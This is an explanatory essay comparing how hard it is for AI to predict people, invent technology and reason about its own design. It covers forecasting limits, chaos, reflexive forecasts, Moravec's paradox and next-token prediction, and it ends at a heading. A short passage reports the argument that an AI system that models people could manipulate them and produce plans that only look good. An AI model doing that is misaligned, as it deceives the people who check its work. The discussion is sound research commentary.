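# Which cognitive tasks are likely to stay hard for advanced AI: predicting people, inventing technology and reasoning about its own design

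## What it means for a task to be hard for AI

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which mental tasks it will master last. Some expect human behaviour to stay hard to predict long after AI designs better engines than engineers do. Others expect AI to predict people well early on, while laboratory work continues to hold up new technology. Still others doubt that the order will matter for long.

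A task can be hard for AI in several ways, and forecasters do not always say which one they mean. Suppose one AI system has to predict which party a named voter will choose, given her age, job, town and views on immigration. Another is given the loads on a steel bracket and has to find a lighter shape that still bears them. Which system will be first to do its job better than any person could? The answer depends partly on what "hard" means.

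### Three tasks

The voter example illustrates human modelling, which is predicting or explaining what people will think, decide or do, individually or in groups. The bracket example illustrates engineering design, which is finding a specification for a device, material or program that meets stated requirements.

Forecasters often also consider self-modelling, which is an AI system's reasoning about its own workings, abilities and future behaviour, or about the design of its successors. This ranges from knowing basic facts about itself to doing the research needed to build a better AI system. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about making AI safe, gives "I run on computing hardware" as an example of a basic fact.

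The three kinds of task overlap. An AI system that writes the program for its successor is doing engineering design and self-modelling at once. Designing a transit network for a new city is engineering, but Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that it is hard even to specify such a task without modelling the people who will ride on the network.

### Late, capped or costly

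A task may be hard in the sense that AI reaches human level on it late, as happened with chess. The encyclopedia entry *Relative ability* places chess programs on a scale of ability by date: in 1966 they could do nothing that a human master could not, in 1986 they were clearly weaker than a master but could make surprising moves, and by 2006 they always won.

A task may also be hard because nobody can do it well, however intelligent they are. We call such a task capped. Predicting the toss of a fair coin is capped because the available information does not determine the result.

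Or each success may cost a great deal of time, money or experiment. Call that costly.

A task can be hard in one of these ways but not another. Performance at predicting a coin toss is capped, but AI was never late to match people at it, because the simplest program does as well as the best human guesser at no cost. The opposite pattern appears in *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay that proposes an "effort axis" separate from strength. Its example is OpenAI's o3, first shown in December 2024, which scored 87.5% on a set of 100 puzzles, against about 64% for the average paid online worker. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and produced 5.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over the whole set, or 57 million per puzzle. A person solves one for about $5. o3 was therefore superhuman by score, at least compared with the average worker, but far behind on cost. Costs of this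 kind tend to fall from one model to the next, so a task that is expensive for AI now may not stay expensive for long.

When a task requires slow or expensive work outside the AI system, a better model may not remove that work. This is common in engineering. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave the model GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a surgeon expands inside an artery, and a budget of 15 simulations of about two hours each. The model could change about 1,650 numbers in the stent's geometry, and it cut the chosen measure of strain by 32%. The model calls cost US$19, but the simulations took about thirty hours of computing, and a person had to write the simulation set-up beforehand. Checking an earlier design in a more faithful simulation took 17 to 39 hours per run. Physical stents would still need to be tested after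 all this.

In *Rethinking AI*, the writer Constantin expects the industry to eventually create minds that are intelligent in every sense that people are. She also bets that no version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, will replace laboratory experiments in biotechnology. Her position makes sense only if how long AI takes to become capable of a task is separate from the resources the task requires. On her view, an AI system could be as clever as any chemist and still have to wait for experimental results.

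*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 engineering design briefs. One was for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle, which had to survive a rollover without buckling. The researchers checked each design with finite element analysis, a simulation that divides a part into small cells and computes how each one responds to the load. None of 400 first attempts met every requirement in its brief. With up to ten attempts per brief and feedback after each, GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 9 of the 50 briefs, using an average of 68 minutes of model time per brief.

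That looks late and somewhat costly. It does not look capped, because the share of requirements met kept rising with feedback, from 38.8% in a two-attempt run to 60.5% in the longest run. The test also partly measures paperwork, since several of the nine passes came from repairing missing labels in files whose structure was already mostly sound. GPT-5.5 is also an older model than the one that redesigned the stent.

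### Ceiling and headroom

A task's ceiling is the best performance any reasoner could reach with the information available. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. If a task has no headroom, no AI system will beat the best people at it, however capable it becomes.

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied what chaos theory implies for the limits of intelligence, points out that a task can have little headroom either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it poorly. His example of an easy task is tic-tac-toe, which a person can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon. This is why Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, defines a superintelligence as a system that is, in every cognitive domain, either far better than all humans or at least optimal. Without the second condition, no system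 could qualify, because none can beat perfect play at tic-tac-toe.

*Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) bears on how much room there is to improve predictions of how people vote. It compares language models with standard statistical classifiers, using a survey of Germans interviewed after the 2017 federal election. The task was to predict each person's reported vote, out of eight possible outcomes, from a dozen or so answers on matters such as income, religion and immigration. Both kinds of method were trained on 80% of the respondents and tested on the rest, and they performed about equally well.

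Methods this different may have performed equally well because a dozen answers don't contain much more information about the vote than both had already extracted. But the language models were small, and a stronger one might find a pattern that all of these methods missed. The experiment clearly shows that performance depends on the information supplied. The best single predictor by far was party identification, the party a person feels close to in general, and every method did worse without it. We therefore can't say how predictable a voter is without specifying what the predictor knows about her.

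The difficulty of predicting votes also depends on whether the target is one voter or the whole electorate. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes simulating Czech voters from the social and demographic profiles of real panel members. The simulated party shares missed the result of the 2021 parliamentary election by about as much as the main Czech polling agencies' late estimates did. This was hardly a forecast, since the models came out well after the election and their training text may have included its result. Even a perfect match on party shares would not show that a model can predict how a particular person votes, because the totals stay the same if it swaps two voters' parties and gets both people wrong.

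For a given material, there is some mass below which no shape of bracket will carry the load, and nobody knows in general how close human designers come to such physical limits. Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, suspects that they are not close at all. He argues that people are very bad at mental arithmetic for the size of their brains because evolution never rewarded it. Evolution may not have rewarded engineering much either, since a good spear needs only one inventor and everyone else can copy it. Nobody would notice the weakness, because every other animal is worse. His argument is a guess, as he acknowledges.

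The phrase "human-level AI" doesn't fit this well, because a system's skill profile, meaning its strengths and weaknesses compared with people's, may look nothing like a person's. As *Relative ability* observes, "human-equivalent" suggests a machine about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which nobody is likely to build.

### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no events, forecasters commonly measure skill with the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that Anna will vote and a 30% chance that Ben will. If Anna votes and Ben doesn't, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who says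 50% for every event always gets 0.25.

The same arithmetic puts a number on the ceiling. Suppose that the available information leaves an event with a chance *p*, and a forecaster states the probability *q*. The expected score is then

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Better reasoning can shrink the second term to zero by bringing *q* closer to *p*. It cannot reduce the first term, the irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect reasoner. For events with a 70% chance, the irreducible error is 0.21. A forecaster who scores 0.22 on such events is nearly perfect, although 0.22 looks only slightly better than the 0.25 of someone who knows nothing. A raw Brier score is therefore little guide to how much a forecaster could improve unless one also knows how predictable the events were.

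### How developers train a language model

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are language models. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. This reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 if the model gave the token 50% and about 0.11 if it gave 90%.

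Developers don't write rules about voters or brackets into a model. It learns whatever it can do with either by lowering that penalty on text in which people describe at length what they and others think and do. Developers don't write the weights by hand either, so they have no plain description of how the model works that they could give it to read.

Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means continuing the same training procedure on examples of a particular task. Holtdirk and colleagues did this with their survey. They turned each respondent's answers into a short text, put the person's party at the end, and applied the penalty only to the model's prediction of the party. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works only when attempts can be scored, which takes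 seconds for a program that comes with tests but ten years for a ten-year business strategy.

A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. In the stent experiment, the harness built each design the model proposed, simulated it and returned the results to the model as text and data.

### Why the order matters

The most familiar reason to care which tasks are hard for AI is the effect on jobs. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that what is easy for a person is often hard for a machine, and vice versa. He thought this was because evolution has had longer to perfect the older skills. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* accepts part of this explanation, but objects that communication is an old skill and computers already far outpace people in bandwidth. It uses a revised account to project which tasks employers will automate first. If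 Moravec was roughly right, work that depends on reading other people should be automated later than work that depends on calculation.

The order in which AI gains abilities also affects which dangers arrive first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence (Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Kumar and Garrabrant see human modelling as a danger in itself. They argue that a system with an accurate model of people is only a short step from one that manipulates them. Such a model also makes the system's work harder to check. A transit plan that looks good probably is good if the system that produced it knows nothing about people, but a system that knows what people approve of may produce a plan that only looks good.

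Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* imagines an AI that is excellent with material objects and technology but that its builders, for safety, keep from modelling minds in any detail, including its own. A commenter on the entry finds this improbable. He writes that people would be unlikely to give up so much usefulness for safety, and that an AI system that becomes dangerous once it starts to think about people already has something deeply wrong with it.

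How long a task stays hard for AI also depends on whether AI speeds up its own development. If an AI system is good at designing successors, AI will master other tasks sooner, including those the system itself does poorly. Knight Lee gives the example of a system that is good at engineering but bad at planning, and that might build a second system without that weakness.

Forecasters hold four main views on the order in which AI will master these tasks. One is that people will stay harder to model than machines, because chaos and other sources of irreducible error keep predictions of people from becoming very accurate. Another is that AI will find it easier to model people than to invent new technology, since a vast record of human behaviour is already available while inventions need experiments. Those who believe that general ability reaches every task, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list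 of "superpowers" for a superintelligence suggests, expect no lasting difference in difficulty between modelling people and inventing technology. Others hold that AI gets good soonest at whatever people can check quickly, cheaply and reliably, regardless of subject.

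## The view that people will stay harder to model than machines

Someone can expect AI to keep improving and still expect it to predict people poorly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they predict that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people.

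They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible. Others reach a similar conclusion from chaos theory, from the way people react to predictions, from evolution, or from the poor record of the social sciences. Someone can reject one of these arguments without rejecting the rest, and Narayanan himself rejects the one from evolution.

### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor think that machines beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real tasks depend on speed in the same way. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people control the rest. In many other areas, they suspect that trained people, particularly teams, with simple automated tools are already close to the limit set by irreducible error. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and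 persuading people to act against their own interests.

For forecasting, the limit is the irreducible error in the expected Brier score. The formula for that score comes from weighing two cases. With chance *p* the event happens, and a forecaster who said *q* has a squared gap of (1 − *q*)². With chance 1 − *p* it doesn't happen, and the squared gap is *q*². The expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

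where the last step adds and subtracts *p*². The first term is the floor, and it is much higher for some events than for others.

| Chance of the event | Perfect forecaster | Forecaster off by 0.1 | Forecaster who always says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

For events with a 60% chance, a perfect forecaster, who gives the true probability, has an expected score only 0.01 better than one who always says 50%. For events with a 90% chance, the difference is 0.16. The smaller difference would also take longer to detect, because the two would have to forecast nearly 400 independent events of the 60% kind before the expected difference between their average scores reached twice its standard error. If close elections are events of this kind, an AI system could forecast them as well as possible and still score only slightly better than a forecaster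 who always says 50%.

But *p* depends on how much the forecaster can learn from the evidence. Suppose people can only call a large set of events 60% likely, but a closer reading of the same evidence would divide the events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 30% chance. A forecaster who can tell the groups apart has a floor of 0.15, the average of 0.09 and 0.21, instead of 0.24. The formula doesn't rule this out. It gives the best possible score for a forecaster who has already extracted everything from the evidence, and the disagreement is about whether people have done so.

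In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that the irreducible error they described can change over time. Better polling lowers it, and people can learn to make better use of polls. But they deny that forecasting is like chess, where a great deal of computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They hypothesize that the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, so a well-trained team with modest tools can extract almost all the information in the data.

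Their guide also answers Scott Alexander, one of the people behind the rival forecast *AI 2027*. Alexander had objected that evolution didn't select people for accurate forecasting, so there is no particular reason to think it took them to the limit of that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant what people can do with their tools, not their biological ability. A modern forecaster has polls, statistics and computers, and her ability grows with her tools, which include AI.

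That deals with the savannah, but it makes the human side of the comparison hard to define. If the forecaster's tools include the AI system she is competing with, she can copy its answer and never lose by much. The prediction is risky only if her tools are simple, as in the original essay. The essay also leaves open how much to allow for small human failings such as poor calibration, a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. This allowance could decide the contest, because on events with a 60% chance, shifting every forecast by 0.1 adds as much error as knowing nothing and forecasting 50%.

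Persuasion fits the formula less well, because a persuader tries to change an outcome and can adjust after every reply. Narayanan and Kapoor stress what the listener stands to lose. In one evaluation of language models for dangerous capabilities, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the model. Others had a little at stake, such as a £20 bonus that the model tried to get them to give to charity. Neither test shows much about whether a model could talk someone into a ruinous act, and the researchers who ran them acknowledged that the setting was artificial. Nobody is likely to run an experiment that would settle the question, because it would have to put people at risk of ruin.

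A forecaster can lower the floor by gathering more information, but this is often slow when the information is about people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any person after a few hours of play against itself, but no government will try out a thousand tax codes so that a machine can learn from the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that new social knowledge will often require experiments on people or organisations. They think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly. They also count drug trials among such experiments, so the same obstacle slows down some inventions.

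### Chaos

Some prediction error might remain even for a reasoner with excellent instruments and unlimited computing power. A system is chaotic if small errors in knowledge of its present state grow exponentially with time. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* introduces an investigation of such systems by Jeffrey Heninger and a colleague, who argue that chaos limits how well any intelligence can do some things, including predict human brains.

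Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and a meteorologist replaces her instruments with ones that are a thousand times more accurate. Her forecast now starts with a thousandth of the old error. In 20 days the error doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024, so it is back to about where it started with the old instruments. The new instruments have therefore extended her useful forecast by about 20 days. To extend it by another 20, she needs instruments a thousand times more accurate again. Each further day is harder to gain than the last, and eventually the physical limits of measurement rule out any further gain.

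Pinball reaches that point quickly. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay that otherwise argues against Heninger's side, repeats an estimate that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom, roughly a ten-billionth of a metre, becomes more than two centimetres, about the size of the ball. AI Impacts puts the limit of prediction at 12 bounces, even in principle, because no instrument could locate the ball more precisely than to within an atom's width.

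AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence on chaos in people, from single neurons up to societies. In one network of coupled neurons from guinea pigs, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend predictions by no more than a tenth of a second. Electrical recordings from the scalp during an epileptic seizure are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise.

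Brains also move in and out of chaos. The neurons that process smell in rabbits normally fire chaotically, but they fire periodically when the animal meets a smell it has learned. Retinas respond in a regular pattern to a slowly flashing light, and chaotically once it flashes more than about 15 times a second. AI Impacts calls the stronger claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general "clearly false". It concludes only that where the brain is behaving chaotically, nobody can predict its detailed activity more than about a second ahead, however well they know its present state.

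If that is right, an AI system could not predict a person by running a copy of her brain, because the copy would soon diverge from the original wherever the chaos mattered. Nor could the system try out a thousand sentences on the copy and pick the one that works. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares this with weather forecasting. More than about ten days ahead, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does worse than historical averages. For people, the equivalent may be rules of thumb about how others tend to behave. We get some of ours by putting ourselves in another person's place, which amounts to using one brain as a rough model of another. An AI system with a very different structure may not be able to do this as well.

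Chaos has little effect on many predictions about people. A woman who has voted for the same party for thirty years will probably do so again, even if chaos in her brain makes it impossible to predict the exact words she will use at the polling station. When individual behaviour is chaotic, its statistics may still be stable enough to predict, although in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably. The evidence for chaos in societies is weaker still. AI Impacts cites chaotic traffic flow and some disputed findings about financial markets, and admits to having little expertise in this area.

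Engineers can often avoid chaos because they need only one design that works, and they can choose one whose behaviour they can predict. If a thin bracket might buckle in a way that depends on tiny flaws, an engineer can make it thicker. Traffic engineers try to lay out roads so that traffic flows smoothly. Someone who has to predict how a particular person will vote can't choose a more predictable person instead.

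This is probably the best argument for a lasting difference between people and machines, but it has exceptions on both sides. Some requirements force engineers to deal with chaos, such as turbulent airflow over a wing, though averages such as the total drag are usually enough. And anyone with the power to set rules can make people more predictable, for example with timetables, queues and contracts.

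*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos prevented a superintelligence from planning, it would also prevent people from planning, which they do all the time. Defending the argument from chaos would require claiming that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, which is hard to believe if one expects science to continue. The essay adds that one can sometimes control what one can't predict. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but a rapid vibration will hold it upright.

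Whether this works for brains is unclear. Steering a chaotic system requires correcting it faster than its errors grow. AI Impacts estimates that complete control of a brain would take more than one correction a second, some of them microscopic and inside the brain. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* contrasts the success of weather forecasting with the failure of attempts to steer storms. After one attempt, a hurricane turned 130 degrees and hit Georgia. The neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan is more hopeful than AI Impacts and considers the brain's chaos a feature that we can control. A persuader rarely wants complete control, though. A fraudster, for example, only needs the victim to transfer the money.

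### When people react to the forecast

Publishing a forecast about people can change what they do, whereas announcing a comet's path doesn't alter its course. Voters who see a poll may join the side that is winning, or stay at home because the result looks certain. A forecast that would have been right if nobody had published it can then turn out wrong, but it doesn't follow that every public forecast of what people will do must fail.

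Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and early AI, showed in 1954 that this doesn't follow. Suppose that when a forecaster announces a turnout of *x*, the actual turnout is

0.6 − 0.2*x*

so that a higher forecast keeps more people at home. If she announces 60%, only 48% vote. If she learns from this and announces 48%, then 50.4% vote. But she can take the reaction into account in advance by looking for the value of *x* that makes the forecast and the outcome equal:

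*x* = 0.6 − 0.2*x*, so 1.2*x* = 0.6 and *x* = 0.5

She announces 50%, people react to it, and 50% vote. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

As in the example, some announced turnout will match the actual turnout whenever actual turnout varies continuously with the announcement. Turnout always lies between 0 and 1, so on a graph with announced turnout along the bottom and actual turnout up the side, the curve runs without a break from the left edge of a square to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. Simon used a more general result of this kind, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

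If people's reaction to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays correct once announced. For example, if 70% of people vote when forecast turnout is below 60%, and 40% vote when it is 60% or more, every possible forecast is wrong. A critic of Simon's proof objected that Simon was not justified in treating the quantities as continuous. With millions of voters, the objection matters little if turnout changes gradually with the forecast, since rounding to a whole voter hardly changes the result. It matters more when everyone reacts to the same threshold.

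Simon (1997) returned to the question more than forty years later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*. His result shows that a correct public forecast can exist, but not that anyone can find it. In the example, the forecaster had to know the numbers 0.6 and 0.2, which describe how people respond to forecasts, and learning those numbers requires modelling people. There may also be several fixed points. If depositors withdraw their money when they hear that a bank will fail, "the bank will fail" and "the bank is safe" can both be correct forecasts, and publishing either one helps make it come true.

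Financial markets are a harder case because traders profit from acting on forecasts. If someone finds a pattern in prices, traders exploit it until it disappears. AI Impacts suspects that this, more than chaos, is why markets are unpredictable. An AI system could avoid some of these difficulties by keeping its forecasts private, if nobody could infer them from its actions or its owner's.

The philosophical paper *Reflexivity and fragility* gives a reason to think that such reactions aren't the main problem. It distinguishes reflexivity, in which studying something changes it, from fragility, in which causal relations hold only intermittently or briefly. After comparing cases with and without each, it concludes that fragility is what matters. Suppose governments lose votes because of high unemployment at three elections but not at the fourth. A forecaster who learned the pattern from the first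 three will be wrong about the fourth even if she keeps her forecast secret. Neither secrecy nor Simon's fixed point would help an AI system with this problem.

### Evolution and the human standard

The arguments so far concern the ceiling, while another concerns the human performance that an AI system has to beat. It starts from Moravec's paradox, Hans Moravec's observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that skill at perceiving and moving evolved over a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. He thought people are so good at the older skills that they misjudge how difficult those skills are.

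If understanding other people is an evolutionarily old skill, an AI system that models people has to compete with an ability that evolution has refined for a very long time. Humans would be weaker competition at engineering, an ability that Knight Lee guesses evolution never rewarded.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the best-developed modern version of this view. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns thirty. Leading AI systems had already used at least this much computation in training, and had learned from far more data than any person encounters. Erdil concludes that where people still did better, their brains must be using better methods of learning.

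Evolution can't have supplied the knowledge itself, because by Erdil's figures the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take up about 100 terabytes, while the whole human genome holds about 400 megabytes. Evolution could improve the brain's general design, its instincts and the way it learns, and would have done so most thoroughly for skills that are both ancient and important for survival and reproduction. Erdil therefore expects surgeons, plumbers and car mechanics to be automated later than software engineers or mathematicians.

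Popular accounts of Moravec's paradox often list judging other people's motives among the old skills, which would put it with the plumber's dexterity. This has some merit, since animals that live in groups have to work out who will fight and who will share, and those that misjudge it leave fewer offspring. Erdil doesn't include social skills on his list, but he does discuss basic communication. He thinks it was under little selection pressure for most of its history, because being good at it brings few benefits when everyone else is bad at it. He also regards managing large organisations, which consists largely of dealing with people, as a very new skill that people are especially bad at.

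Erdil also offers a rule of thumb for identifying the tasks at which AI will catch up with people early. If the best people are far better than the typical person after the same amount of practice, evolution probably hasn't optimised the skill much. Almost everyone can tell an angry face from a frightened one, but superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts about world events, are much better than most people at forecasting them. The rule is loose, as he admits, but it suggests that AI would catch up late at reading someone face to face and early at forecasting an election. The evolutionary argument therefore gives little support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about elections.

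Narayanan wouldn't want to rely on Moravec's paradox, which *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) says nobody has ever tested. Testing it would require sampling all tasks and comparing how hard they are for people and for AI. Many tasks, such as measuring the brightness of an image, are easy for both, and many are hard for both. AI researchers mostly ignore the easy ones because they are boring and the hard ones because progress seems hopeless. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, so the negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI comes from how researchers chose the tasks. His examples of tasks that are hard for both include predicting stock prices and picking hit songs. Both are predictions about people, and evolution hasn't given people much skill at either.

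His other evidence is the history of computer vision, which was a standard example of an old skill that machines couldn't match until performance at recognising objects jumped around 2012. The main ideas behind that jump existed before Moravec published his book. Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could master without the common sense underneath it. Erdil's version partly survives this criticism, because he gives two conditions for a skill to be highly optimised and doesn't just assert that things people find easy are hard for machines. But it still rests on a rough comparison between brains and computers, and computer vision shows that machines can learn an old and important skill with enough data and computing power.

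### The record of the social sciences

*Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, by Herrmann, Mohseni and Avakian, begins by contrasting astronomers, who correctly calculated months in advance where Comet NEOWISE would appear in the sky, with political scientists, whose elaborate models of elections are often wrong. The paper also quotes a guide to how researchers judge statistical models by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, where 1 would be perfect. According to the guide, researchers in the pure sciences tend to dismiss a model with an R² below 0.6, while 0.1 can be good enough in the social sciences.

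The simplest explanation is that people are more complicated than comets, and if so, they should be harder for AI to model too. Herrmann, Mohseni and Avakian show that one field could look harder than another even if its questions were no harder on average, though they don't deny that people are complicated.

In their model, each field is a set of prediction tasks of varying difficulty, and people judge the field by its greatest success, which comes on its easiest task. Physics has a reputation for stunning predictions because physicists were free to look for questions that have stunning answers. A physicist who can't follow the individual particles in a gas may study its temperature and pressure instead. But if a government asks an education researcher whether a programme will raise pupils' future earnings, she can't switch to an easier question. The three call this the Rigid Demands hypothesis.

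To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the difficulties of questions in both fields are spread evenly and at random between 0 and 1. The difficulties of *n* questions divide this interval into *n* + 1 gaps, and by symmetry each gap has an expected length of 1/(*n* + 1). The easiest question lies one gap above zero, so this is also its expected difficulty. In a field that has tried 99 questions, the easiest has an expected difficulty of 0.01. In a field limited to 9 questions, the figure is 0.1. The second field's greatest success is therefore expected to come on a question ten times as hard as the first field's, even though a typical question in either field has a difficulty of 0.5.

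Their second hypothesis, Fruit in the Hand, is that people solved the easiest problems about people before there was any science. For example, anyone can predict very reliably that if someone in a quiet room of philosophers suddenly screams and throws a glass at the wall, everyone will look up, startled, but no journal would publish that prediction. If the easiest task is removed from the field with *n* tasks, its best remaining result lies two gaps above zero, at 2/(*n* + 1). For the field with 9 questions this is 0.2, twenty times the figure for the freer field with 99.

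The model assumes equal difficulty, so the gap comes entirely from freedom and familiarity. But its authors give only even odds that the two hypotheses together explain more than 1% of the variance in performance between disciplines, and at most a 1% chance that they explain more than half of it. They expect most of the difference to have other causes, including real differences in difficulty.

One reader of their essay objected that it was unfair to remove the easy tasks from only one side, since evolution gave people a folk physics as well as a folk psychology. Anyone can throw a stone and roughly picture where it will land. Another reader denied that physicists had swapped hard questions for easy ones, pointing out that they set out to explain how the heavens move, then heat and electricity, then the inside of the atom, and largely succeeded each time. One author replied that laboratories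 abandon vast numbers of questions which everybody then forgets, but agreed that the hypotheses account for only a modest part of the difference.

Other readers blamed the researchers. One suspected that physics has attracted abler people. Another thought that a science goes wrong when the public badly wants answers that researchers have no good way to find, because journalists and funders then reward confident nonsense. If either is right, the social sciences have a poor record partly because people have done the work badly, and an AI system would have more room to improve on it. The record then couldn't show that people are close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe they are in forecasting.

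Physics may be the wrong comparison when the question is whether predicting people is harder than engineering design. Like the education researcher, an engineer usually can't choose her question, because the client wants a bracket that bears a particular load. But she can choose any design that meets the requirement. If 99 designs would work, she needs to find only the easiest one, whereas an election forecaster has to predict the one result that occurs.

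## The view that people are easier for AI to model than new technology is to invent

Even when many designs would work, an engineer still has to find out that a particular one does. She can calculate this for a steel bracket because others have already measured the properties of steel. For a new kind of machine, the measurements may not exist, and she can get them only by making and testing parts. But people have left an enormous written record of what they say and do, and developers train language models on much of it. Anyone who thinks this difference is decisive will expect AI to model people well while new technology still depends on laboratory tests.

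The case for this view combines arguments from people who disagree with each other. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument about the written record, but he also thinks a superintelligence would invent new technology very quickly. Critics who dispute his claim about technology mostly don't discuss how well AI can model people.

### What predicting text rewards

AGI Friday's newsletter essay *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that a model trained on human writing could become cleverer than the cleverest writers. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) explains that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The writer can pick the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. A model sees the large number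 first, so it has to factor it to predict the primes, which is very hard. Similarly, a reporter only has to write down who won yesterday's election, but a model that has seen no other account of it has to forecast the winner.

The same applies to people's thoughts. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of her. Yudkowsky also imagines someone making up nonsense words and ending with "mongo". A mind that had read everything she ever posted might have given that word a 20% chance, so its penalty in training would be −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. A model that gave equal probability to a million made-up words would get a penalty of 13.8. Training would therefore favour the better model of her, even if none of her friends could have guessed the word.

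More generally, suppose the next token is *i* with chance *pᵢ*, and the model gives it probability *qᵢ*. The expected penalty is

Σ *pᵢ* ln(1/*qᵢ*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(1/*pᵢ*) + Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

As with the Brier score, the first part is irreducible error. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. If a woman asks for tea 80% of the time and coffee 20% of the time, a model that gives those probabilities has an expected penalty of 0.50, and a model that gives each drink 50% has 0.69. The formula doesn't depend on how well a person would do, so training keeps rewarding a better model of people beyond human level, until only the irreducible error is left. Training can't reduce that error, even if it is large because chaos makes someone's next word unpredictable.

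Rewarding a skill in training doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. Yudkowsky called it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human, and several readers objected. One pointed out that he was comparing nearly perfect prediction of text with an ordinary person's performance in ordinary life, and that people aren't perfect at their own tasks either. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. The reader who proposed this reading added that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess.

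The reward for learning such patterns may also be tiny. If only one token in a million offers a chance like the one with "mongo", a model that exploits every such chance lowers its average penalty by about 0.000012. Training may lower the penalty more by using the model's limited capacity for more common patterns. Yudkowsky notes that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps what a writer may have polished for hours. As he says, this makes the task harder, but it also makes a model less likely to master it. Developers now also train models in other ways, so the practical question is no longer how far text prediction alone could go.

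Internet text helps AI more with modelling people than with inventing technology, because almost every letter, review, quarrel and novel is a sample of human behaviour, and next year's people will be much like the people who wrote them. Learning to predict this text also rewards an understanding of physics and chemistry, since it includes the results sections of scientific papers, but a machine that works on a new principle may resemble nothing in it.

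### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

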